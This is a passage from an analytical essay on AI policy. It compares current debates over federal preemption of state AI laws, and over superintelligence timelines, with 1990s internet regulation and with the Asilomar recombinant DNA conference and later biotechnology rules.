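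The European Union (EU) responded with general laws. Its General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, for example to children or elections, and submit to independent audits. The US Congress passed no comparable law, but California adopted a broad privacy law in 2018 and other states followed.

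People who compare AI with this stage want governments to act sooner this time. Richards (2025), a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the internet had brought new crimes, isolation and political radicalisation along with its benefits. He expects AI to bring new dangers too and thinks states should be free to deal with them as they appear.

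### The 1990s in Congress, 2025 and 2026

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest argument from the 1990s at a May 2025 hearing, published as the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said the United States regulated lightly, deregulating telecommunications in 1996 and stopping states from taxing the internet in 1998, and that by 2000 it had had five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment growth. Europe regulated heavily, he added, and the American economy, which was about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger. Cruz concluded that Congress should treat AI as it treated the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who testified next, also wanted to see the internet's success repeated.

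In September that year, Cruz called the approach "a playbook that works" in *Will AI's Future be American?* His bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI developers ask federal agencies to waive or change a rule for two years. He considers state AI laws unnecessary because criminal, contract and consumer protection law already apply to AI, as does tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages.

Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar case at the hearing where Richards spoke. He credited Congress with letting digital technology be "born free" and warned that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. He argued that a law in one large state could in effect bind everyone, since companies would have to build for the strictest rules. He wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models but let states keep punishing harmful uses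 of AI under their general laws.

Congress had already rejected a cruder version. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, a 2025 budget bill initially contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, meant to keep the law consistent and give Congress time to write a national framework. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

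In 2026 supporters of overriding state AI laws asked for less or offered more in return. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding those laws for only three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That month the White House was also negotiating to pair an override with federal laws on children's online safety, age checks and digital replicas of people (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). By September a Senate draft that would override state laws would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

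The argument has moved away from the 1990s as well. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that overriding state laws was not a goal in itself and that companies needed one consistent standard. He gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The internet's history supports his point, since the dot-com boom peaked and collapsed within three years of Congress passing the tax moratorium in October 1998.

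The R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* makes clear that the 1998 moratorium was for three years, not ten, as Cruz told the committee. It covered taxes and left states free to pass other laws about the internet. Section 230 went further, but it too dealt with one problem, liability for what other people post. Neither is much of a precedent for stopping states from regulating AI in general.

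Even the phrase "light touch" had a narrower meaning at the time. In a joint statement with Australia, the White House (1998) used it to describe how governments should regulate when regulation is necessary.

### How AI can be in 1997 and 1999 at once

The analyst Benedict Evans says AI is in "1997". The summary of his interview in *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, from Lenny's Newsletter, describes that stage as early, exciting and deeply uncertain. He expects AI to matter as much as the internet or the mobile phone, but no more. His date makes sense if he is thinking of products. In 1997 Google was a student project, Facebook was seven years away, and Netscape and AOL looked like the leading internet companies. If AI is at the same point, most of the products that will define it don't exist yet, and a company that plans around today's chatbots may be preparing for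 the wrong products.

Investors who compare AI today to the internet in 1999 are thinking about spending. Smith reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pledged $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI. By one critic's count, five large companies would have spent about $560 billion on AI infrastructure in two years and earned only $35 billion from AI. But the leading AI companies, unlike many dot-coms, have large revenues. OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach $20 billion by the end of 2025, up from about $6 billion at the start of the year.

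Evans and a worried investor can both be right, because Evans is judging the technology and the investor is judging the market. Altman made both judgments in August 2025, when he said that investors were overexcited about AI and that it was the most important development in a very long time. Someone who said in early 2000 that the internet would change the economy was correct, but would still have lost most of any money they had put in an index of technology shares.

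A third clock, for regulation, measures the laws in force and the harm that people have recorded.

| Clock | What it measures | AI's date | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | which products exist and what people do with them | 1997, according to Evans | don't assume that today's products or companies will last |
| Finance | spending and share prices compared with revenue | 1999, for those who expect a crash | don't build for demand that may arrive years later |
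| Regulation | laws in force and recorded harm | about 1997 for federal law, after 2016 for complaints of harm | study how officials handled a widely used product with few rules of its own |

AI regulation in the United States doesn't match any single year of the internet's history. Congress has no general law for frontier AI, much as it had little law for websites in 1997. But hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and state attorneys general are suing over harm to children, which resembles the years after 2016. Evans's date may be useful to entrepreneurs, but it isn't a reason for senators to copy the laws of 1997.

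Each aspect of the comparison should have its own test. For finance, unused capacity is a better sign of a bubble than high share prices, since investors can be right to pay a lot for a growing company. In 1999, telecommunications companies were laying fibre that nobody used. In May 2026, by contrast, Fortune reported that Anthropic was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope with its growth. That counts against the comparison with 1999 for now, although the data centres still under construction could create excess capacity later.

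A financial crash can also affect a technology's progress. After the dot-com crash, the fibre stayed in the ground, and companies could use it cheaply for years. AI chips lose their value much faster as better ones appear, so an AI crash would leave less useful infrastructure behind. Frontier models also cost far more to develop than most websites did, so a loss of funding could slow AI's technical progress more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet's.

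### Did the rules of the 1990s cause the growth?

Netscape, Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started in 1994 or 1995, before Section 230, the Framework or the tax moratorium existed, so those measures can't have started the boom. Supporters of light regulation can answer that the federal government was already leaving the internet alone, and that the later decisions assured companies it would continue to. That reply is fair, but it makes the specific laws less important.

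The US government had also shaped the internet industry long before the deregulation of 1996. Vermeer thinks the early internet may be a best case for a partnership led by the private sector, but in his account the government first paid for the research and bought the risky early versions. Richards points out that defence contracts, intellectual property law and securities law shaped Silicon Valley from the beginning. Copying only the 1996 deregulation would leave out the earlier steps of a long public programme.

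Section 230 is the most likely to have affected how the internet developed. Google started in 1998, Facebook in 2004 and YouTube in 2005, and all of them depend on material that other people produce. Under the rule in the Prodigy case, a company that removed some offensive posts could have been liable for defamation in any post it left up. YouTube might have existed without Section 230, but it would probably have been much more cautious about what it let people upload.

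The same protection may not cover AI companies. Section 230 applies to what other people post, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers, so courts may well hold the company responsible for them. If so, AI companies will have no counterpart to the most important internet law of the 1990s and will face lawsuits that websites escaped. This partly supports Cruz's position, since he relies on existing tort law to deal with harm from AI. But it also makes his light-touch approach different from that of the 1990s, when Congress blocked many such lawsuits.

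The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than it looks. Cruz attributes America's lead to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and the rules for websites didn't affect drilling. Population growth and exchange rates also explain part of the gap between the two economies. The EU had a stricter privacy law from 1995, which the Clinton administration feared would disrupt the flow of data, but its toughest digital laws came after American companies already dominated the market. European start-ups in the 1990s also faced separate national markets, many languages and a shortage of venture capital. Regulation may have held them back, but we can't tell by how much from the size of the two economies.

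Cruz would do better to compare the internet with encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. Encryption developed in the same country in the same decade, but under much heavier control. The US government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies couldn't export strong ones unless they kept a spare key for the authorities. Vermeer finds some evidence that American software firms lost a significant share of the market to foreign competitors. The controls also slowed the use of encryption in the US, and the weak versions made for export left security flaws that engineers were still finding in 2023.

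This is good evidence that heavy regulation can damage a young technology. It is most relevant to export controls on software, which people can copy and foreign firms can also write. It is less relevant to a state law requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans, such as the one Fiefia proposed in Utah.

Richards argues that law helped the internet grow because people don't use what they don't trust. The Framework supports him, since it said businesses and consumers were wary of the internet because it lacked a predictable legal environment. Lawfare makes the same point about AI, suggesting that even direct constraints on companies could increase public trust and adoption. But he overstates the case when he says that without state privacy and security laws people would still be afraid to give their card details online. California's main laws on data breaches and privacy policies date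 from 2002 and 2003, when millions of Americans were already shopping online. A federal law from the 1970s, which limits a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50, probably did more to reassure them.

Regulation and growth can go together. American technology companies became the richest in the world while states passed laws on data breaches, facial recognition and employers who demand workers' passwords.

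### Did they fix the later problems in place?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the history of internet security to argue for early action. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too disorganised to secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted under a 1986 law, but nobody rebuilt the network. By 2002 companies, governments and millions of users depended on it, and it was too late to make its foundations secure.

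The California report calls this path dependency, meaning that early choices limit later ones. The designers had built the internet for a small community whose members trusted one another, and their conventions outlived that community. On this account, the best time to act came well before 1995, and the years that Cruz calls the dawn of the internet were already late to change its basic design.

The report doesn't show that a government would have used the opportunity well. The official encryption policy, which began during the same period, made the internet less secure. Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but changing it is difficult and costly by the time people can see its effects. He declines to say whether stronger government control of the internet would have been better or worse. The size of the damage is also uncertain.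 The California report puts the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" and, in the next sentence, consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be at least $250 billion.

AI companies can test a model in isolation and withdraw it after release, as the California report acknowledges, whereas nobody could recall the internet. So a flaw in one chatbot is easier to correct than a flaw in a network protocol. The comparison with the internet fits better where many companies build on the same technology, for example if they all adopt the same method for letting AI agents log in to bank accounts and send payments. Officials who want to avoid repeating the mistake made with the internet should look at such methods first.

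Privacy is a better example of the harm waiting can do. The administration had promised in 1997 to reconsider if companies didn't protect it. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, decided that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a law, but Congress never passed a general one. By the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, companies with billions of users had built their business on personal data and had plenty of money to spend on lobbying. At Cruz's own hearing in 2025, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Republican senator Jerry Moran still regretted that Congress had not passed a privacy law.

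The rules of 1997 did not cause that failure by themselves, because they had a provision for review that Congress ignored. Lawmakers in 1995 could not have written sensible rules for Facebook's news feed, which didn't exist yet. But Congress could have acted on privacy in 2000, when the problem was clear and the companies were much smaller.

Most of Cruz's evidence for light regulation ends in that year. His figures on productivity, investment and jobs cover the internet before the worst of the crash and long before platforms dominated it. For the period since, he cites little besides the size of the American economy and the success of its technology companies. In *We Must Do Both*, remarks published by his Senate Commerce Committee, he praises the rules of the 1990s and then proposes to bar children under 13 from social media and to stop companies from using algorithms to push posts to those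 under 17. He may be right on both counts, but if the internet needs such laws now, its history can't show that light regulation was enough.

It seems plausible that the internet's benefits far outweigh its harms. That would justify the American choice to let the internet grow, but not Congress's failure to correct a known problem in the years after 2000, when it could have done so without stopping that growth.

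The internet's history since 1995 supports letting most new AI products onto the market without prior approval, as long as someone has the power to act when harm appears. For the internet, that was often the states. Overriding state AI laws would remove this safeguard unless Congress replaced them with rules at least as strong. A time limit on the override may not help much. As Thierer mentions in another statement to Congress, the internet tax moratorium began as a temporary measure in 1998 and became permanent in 2016.

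## Biotechnology at Asilomar in 1975 and after it became an industry

Biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, before the work had hurt anyone or given them anything to sell. People who want AI developers to slow down or write their own safety rules often cite that pause and the February 1975 conference that followed at Asilomar, on the California coast. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, for instance, likens the biologists to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

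By 1986 biotechnology had companies, patents and drugs on the market, and the US government left biotechnology products to the agencies that already regulated drugs, food and pesticides. Someone who takes 1975 as the precedent will probably tell AI researchers to agree on limits among themselves, while someone who takes 1986 will tell officials to regulate AI products under existing laws.

### From one cancelled experiment to national guidelines

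Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some enzymes that cut DNA leave "sticky ends" that can join to other pieces, as David Baltimore explained in *Asilomar* (2017), a talk about the conference he had helped to organise. A scientist can put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides and may also make the protein that the new gene encodes.

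In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from gut bacteria to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. His student Janet Mertz planned to put such molecules into living bacteria. According to Yi (2025), by the summer of 1971 the plan was worrying other biologists, who feared the bacteria could cause cancer if they escaped and settled in people's guts. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, reports that Berg was annoyed when a colleague, Robert Pollack, complained. Berg then asked other scientists what they thought, and postponed the experiment.

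In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made such experiments much easier, and many more laboratories could soon do them. The scientists who heard him voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. Berg later gave Discover three examples: putting drug-resistance genes into microbes that cause disease, and putting toxin genes or cancer genes into microbes that live in people. Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone knows they all complied. By contrast, one team's refusal in 1939 was enough to defeat Szilárd's request for secrecy about fission.

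About 150 people met at Asilomar and argued for three days about whether to end the pause. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, frightened the audience by explaining what could happen to scientists and their universities if the research injured somebody. One of the lawyers told Michigan Public (2025) that they had also warned that less sympathetic people would take the lead if the scientists didn't. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on one the next day. A large majority backed the organisers' plan to resume the research with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed.

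The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology, turned the plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to use two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For experiments with frog DNA, P2 and a weakened strain were generally enough. Monkey DNA seemed more likely to carry something harmful to people, so those experiments required either P4 or P3 with an even safer strain. The guidelines banned some experiments and any deliberate release of the new organisms.

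The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. One of its own experiments had shown that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature. In 1995, Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer reported that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health and that most were no longer regulated (Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*).

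### The conditions in 1975

Few laboratories worked with recombinant DNA when the pause began, and almost all the early research depended on federal money. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. Nobody had recorded any harm, and no law dealt with the technology.

The NIH could therefore enforce its guidelines by making them a condition of its grants. Companies didn't depend on those grants, but Grace found that they followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities did. The companies had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

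It's hard to say how well the rules worked, because the danger they were meant to prevent turned out to be almost nonexistent. Grace thinks the improved laboratory practice would have helped somewhat in a real emergency. But the weakened bacteria were hardier than the scientists believed, and halving the chance of an escape achieves little if a single escape would be catastrophic. Scientists also tended to consider other people's experiments risky and their own safe. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree on rules that somewhat burden them, though only weak evidence that they will choose rules that are strict enough.

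Grace compared AI with Asilomar in 2015, when people working on AI risk were mostly preparing for events at least 15 years away, whereas the biologists had worried about experiments they could do that week. She also noted that eminent biologists had organised Asilomar, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. Both differences have since shrunk. Hinton and other leading AI scientists now warn about the risks, and companies publish reports of incidents involving AI agents already in use. Although AI's finances have become less like those of biotechnology in 1975, the field is closer to it in these two respects than when Grace wrote.

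### What the organisers left out

Historians have criticised Asilomar for its narrow agenda. Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the meeting was political from the start. She says that the NIH had already decided to develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda to support that decision.

The omission of military uses looks worst in hindsight. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, which made the problem seem largely solved. Five Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic methods. One working group at Asilomar warned about weapons and recommended a ban by treaty, but laboratory precautions could not have stopped a state that wanted dangerous organisms.

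More money was also involved than the public knew. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen both signed the 1974 letter asking for a pause, and in the same year they applied for a patent on their method (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), drawing on the historian Matthew Cobb's work, reports that the application was kept quiet at Asilomar. Company representatives and 16 journalists attended, but public interest groups did not (Cobb's *Money and murder*, 2025).

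Berg and Singer replied that they had left out the ethics of genetic engineering on purpose, because they had little time and altering people's genes was too remote to discuss usefully. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting worked largely because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right, but that limit also meant the agreement covered only the part of the problem on which scientists could agree.

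The public got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to do the research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of mostly non-scientists to study the matter. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. MIT's *New Article by Prof. Robin Scheffler* (2025) introduces a history of how these disputes affected the local biotechnology industry, which became one of the largest in the world. The local law didn't drive the industry away, and companies may have liked knowing what the city expected of them.

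### From Genentech to the Coordinated Framework

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH published its guidelines. In 1978 the company's scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin. Until then, diabetics could get insulin only from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. American regulators approved the new insulin in 1982.

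The law also changed in 1980, when the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living organism. The case concerned a bacterium that an engineer at General Electric had altered to break down crude oil. Four months after the ruling, Genentech sold shares to the public, and the price doubled on the first day. That year Congress also passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which, as The New Atlantis explains, encouraged universities to patent the results of federally funded research and license them to companies.

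The containment rules did not suit many of the new products, such as engineered plants, which farmers can't use inside a sealed laboratory. John Marken, who led a discussion at a 2025 anniversary meeting, points out in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking after Asilomar treated physical containment as equivalent to safety. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a Californian field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, because the NIH had approved the test without properly studying its environmental effects.

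In June 1986, the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new agency and asked Congress for no new law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle drugs and food, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and other microbes released outdoors, and the Department of Agriculture plants and animals. Officials reasoned that risk came from a product's characteristics and effects rather than from the use of gene splicing to make it.

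The agencies did not always follow that principle. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that plants with one precise genetic change still faced stricter rules than plants from ordinary breeding, which can carry many unknown changes. Old laws also suited some products poorly. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon by treating its added DNA as an animal drug. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture decided it didn't need to review a mushroom edited to brown more slowly, because its rules covered plant pests and the mushroom contained no DNA from one.

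### Why Berg doubted that it could happen again

Some of the Asilomar scientists returned for a 25th anniversary meeting in 2000, and they were gloomy about what money had done to their field. Singer said they had not foreseen venture capital or scientists who kept bad results quiet. *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits* (Krieger, 2000) reports that they had in mind the death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger. He died in 1999 in a gene therapy experiment at a University of Pennsylvania institute partly financed by a company its director had founded. After his death, medical centres told the NIH about 691 serious adverse events in other gene therapy experiments, 652 of which they had not reported promptly as required.

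This qualifies Grace's finding that companies obeyed the guidelines. Companies had good reason to be careful with microbes, because an accident with an escaped one would have hurt the company responsible. Reporting a patient's bad reaction could also hurt a company, but that tempted it to say nothing.

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg wrote that he thought a conference like Asilomar on the controversies of that time, such as stem cell research, would end in acrimony and stalemate. One reason was that those disputes involved ethical and religious beliefs that evidence couldn't settle. The other was that many scientists now worked for companies, whereas in the 1970s most had worked for public institutions and could say what they thought. He also advised Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests get involved.

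Gene editing soon tested his view. CRISPR-Cas9, an editing tool developed in 2012 and 2013, made it much easier to alter an embryo's DNA in ways that future generations would inherit. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. The organisers concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Earlier that year, one of the few non-scientists at the 1975 meeting had argued in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that a gathering dominated by scientists would not suit this subject.

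In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other researchers had known about his plans and hadn't stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When prominent scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, equally prominent scientists called it unhelpful. Vermeer attributes the difference from 1975 to a larger and more divided group of people, bigger commercial interests and a question that was ethical as well as technical. Another difference was that CRISPR was cheap and many clinics could handle embryos, so one determined scientist could break the norm.

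The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought it would take at least ten years to build one. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group asked funders not to support such work.

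The warning has gone well so far. Scientists discussed it at a conference in Paris in June 2025, and no company has a product that depends on mirror bacteria. But it is fairly easy to give up something that nobody can yet make. The restraint will be harder to maintain if the last steps toward making the bacteria become simple, as editing embryos did.

### The 2025 meeting

About 50 years after the original conference, biologists, lawyers, historians and others met again near Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They issued no joint statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that they spent the next three months drafting 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of attendees. In 1975, a large majority had voted for one set of rules. The lower threshold let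 participants address subjects that Berg's committee had left out, but a funding agency would find it hard to turn 27 appeals with uncertain support into rules.

One entreaty condemned biological weapons. Another, on AI models that design proteins or DNA, suggested building safeguards into the models and improving the screening of DNA orders so that companies could spot dangerous AI-designed sequences. It also proposed "data access levels", which would restrict access to data and models according to their risk, much as biosafety levels restrict work with germs.

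The participants had a recent example of how such limits can fail. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from all domains of life, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put viral data back in and posted the result online. The entreaty therefore says that access levels wouldn't be enough without other measures, such as checking users' identities.

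### Which year fits AI

By age, AI today is comparable to biotechnology in 1986. AI's breakthrough, AlexNet, came 14 years ago, in 2012. In 1987, biotechnology was 14 years past Boyer's presentation of his method. ChatGPT is four years old, and in 1986 engineered insulin had been approved for four years. Ownership and money also suggest a comparison with 1986 or later.

What people know about the danger is closer to the state of knowledge in 1975.

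| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Biotechnology, 1986 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | universities and public institutes | universities and companies | a few companies |
| Main source of money | public grants | grants and private investment | private investment |
| Products | none | insulin and a few others | in use by hundreds of millions |
| Recorded harm | none | none from engineered organisms | growing but disputed |
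| Evidence on the worst risks | almost none | more than ten years of experiments | little, and soon out of date |
| Rules for laboratories | under negotiation | NIH guidelines, much relaxed | mostly the companies' own |

In 1986 officials could safely ignore how a company had made a product, because more than ten years of experiments had shown that splicing genes was not dangerous in itself. That conclusion has held for later experiments too. With AI, a good safety record for one model is much weaker evidence about the next, which may be able to do things that no earlier model could. An official who copies the 1986 policy for frontier AI is assuming that its methods are not dangerous in themselves, which AI researchers have not established.

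The conditions for a pause like the one in 1974 are mostly missing, though. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examined six cases and found that self-governance is more likely when the risk is salient, the government might step in, the field is small, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. AI now has the support of respected scientists and the threat of government action. But the field is enormous, and no gatekeeper has as much power over AI companies as the NIH had over biologists.

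AI researchers held their own Asilomar meeting in January 2017, before the products arrived. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, invited them to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition wouldn't lead them to cut corners on safety. The principles didn't identify any experiments to stop, and no funder required its grantees to follow them. In 2023 the institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but Vermeer observes that even many of the signatories ignored it.

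The two stages are easy to confuse, as Vermeer's comparison shows. His table of characteristics describes genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar, but it lists development led by private companies as a similarity to AI. Companies led biotechnology only later, and researchers in 1975 could agree on a pause partly because companies did not yet lead. His advice that a moratorium on AI would need a consensus on the risks is sensible, but even with that consensus, AI developers would have to answer to investors.

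People who cite 1986 in favour of light regulation tend to overlook that the agencies were using strong laws. Nobody could sell engineered insulin until the FDA had reviewed tests on patients, and most AI products face no comparable review before release. The same people tend to overlook that the NIH guidelines remained in force for laboratories after the Coordinated Framework took effect. Biotechnology in 1986 therefore had separate rules for research and products, and AI could have both with 1986 alone as the precedent.

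For AI, the product rules would apply to what companies sell, so the agency that regulates medicine would also regulate a chatbot that gives medical advice. The laboratory rules would apply to new models before release, while the developer can still contain them. Anthropic's 2023 policy already does something similar, with safety levels based on biosafety levels, but a company that sets its own level is like the scientists who thought their own experiments were safe. The NIH could impose its levels through grants, but AI companies don't need government grants, so Congress would have to require such levels by law and give an outside body the power to raise or lower them as evidence came in.

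## Matching AI's present maturity or its expected endpoint

Two officials can agree on every fact about AI in December 2026 and still choose different precedents because they expect it to develop differently. An official who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, might study how governments regulated medicines or the internet. One who expects superintelligence by 2028 might study the atomic bomb, although today's chatbots have little in common with it.

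Some people compare both today's AI and its expected endpoint with earlier technologies. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the AI systems of the day carried risks on the scale of other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. They wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. These positions are consistent because they concern different systems, but readers who remember only the IAEA comparison may wrongly think that OpenAI proposed inspecting the chatbots of the time.

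### The case for the present

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for working from AI as it is. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare planning for superintelligence with planning at the start of the Industrial Revolution. People then could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but they could not have prepared for computers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore plan for AI much more advanced than today's, but not for whatever comes after it. The review on Jotwell explains that, on this view, a law passed now to prevent catastrophes from far more general AI would have the wrong targets.

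Forecasts can be right about a technology and wrong about its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". But his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, while the delusions that some users develop with chatbots surprised almost everyone. A legislature that acted on the forecasts of 2021 might have passed a well-designed law against a harm that did not occur.

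They also argue that benefits and harms come when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that use changes slowly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. An article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025) similarly expects AI's full economic impact to take time, because the impacts of steam and electricity did. Most of what AI changes already has a regulator. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts this with space travel and the early internet, where governments had to start from nothing.

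In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few governments can keep from everyone else. AI has no such ingredient; chips come closest, but smugglers already get them into China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. A country also either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its quality. AI has uses in every part of the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy.

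Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, or the international bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. The FDA model can be strict, since nobody may sell a new drug until the agency has reviewed it. They also concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value much more like the bomb's, but they set this possibility aside because they find the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their case against the nuclear model is therefore strong for AI today but applies much less to the endpoint that worries Altman.

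### The case for the endpoint

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if people can still act when it arrives. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and that because the risk might extend to human survival, "we can't just be reactive". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a more general case for acting early when a failure can cascade from one system to the next, as a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool might. An early intervention based on little information may prevent the harm, while a later, better-informed one may come too late.

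Forecast timelines have also become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new estimates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

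If they are right, a description of AI's present maturity will be out of date before most legislatures can finish a bill. Writing rules for the chatbots of 2026 would be like spending the spring of 1945 writing rules for the safe handling of uranium ore. The rules might be good, but they would not help much with the technology that followed.

This case can justify almost anything, because nobody can put a limit on an imagined catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want strong measures where they would stop, such as whether they would ban models that anyone can download or restrict where AI researchers may travel. If these people can't say, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow with every new model.

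### Tooze's objection to both

In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze doubts that any of the familiar comparisons tells us where we are. He thinks that people who feel uncertain turn to history and find a story that reassures them, often because of an ending they leave unspoken. The arms race is a comforting precedent because the superpowers managed it. People talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima. The danger, he writes, is that people looking for reassurance underestimate how new their situation is.

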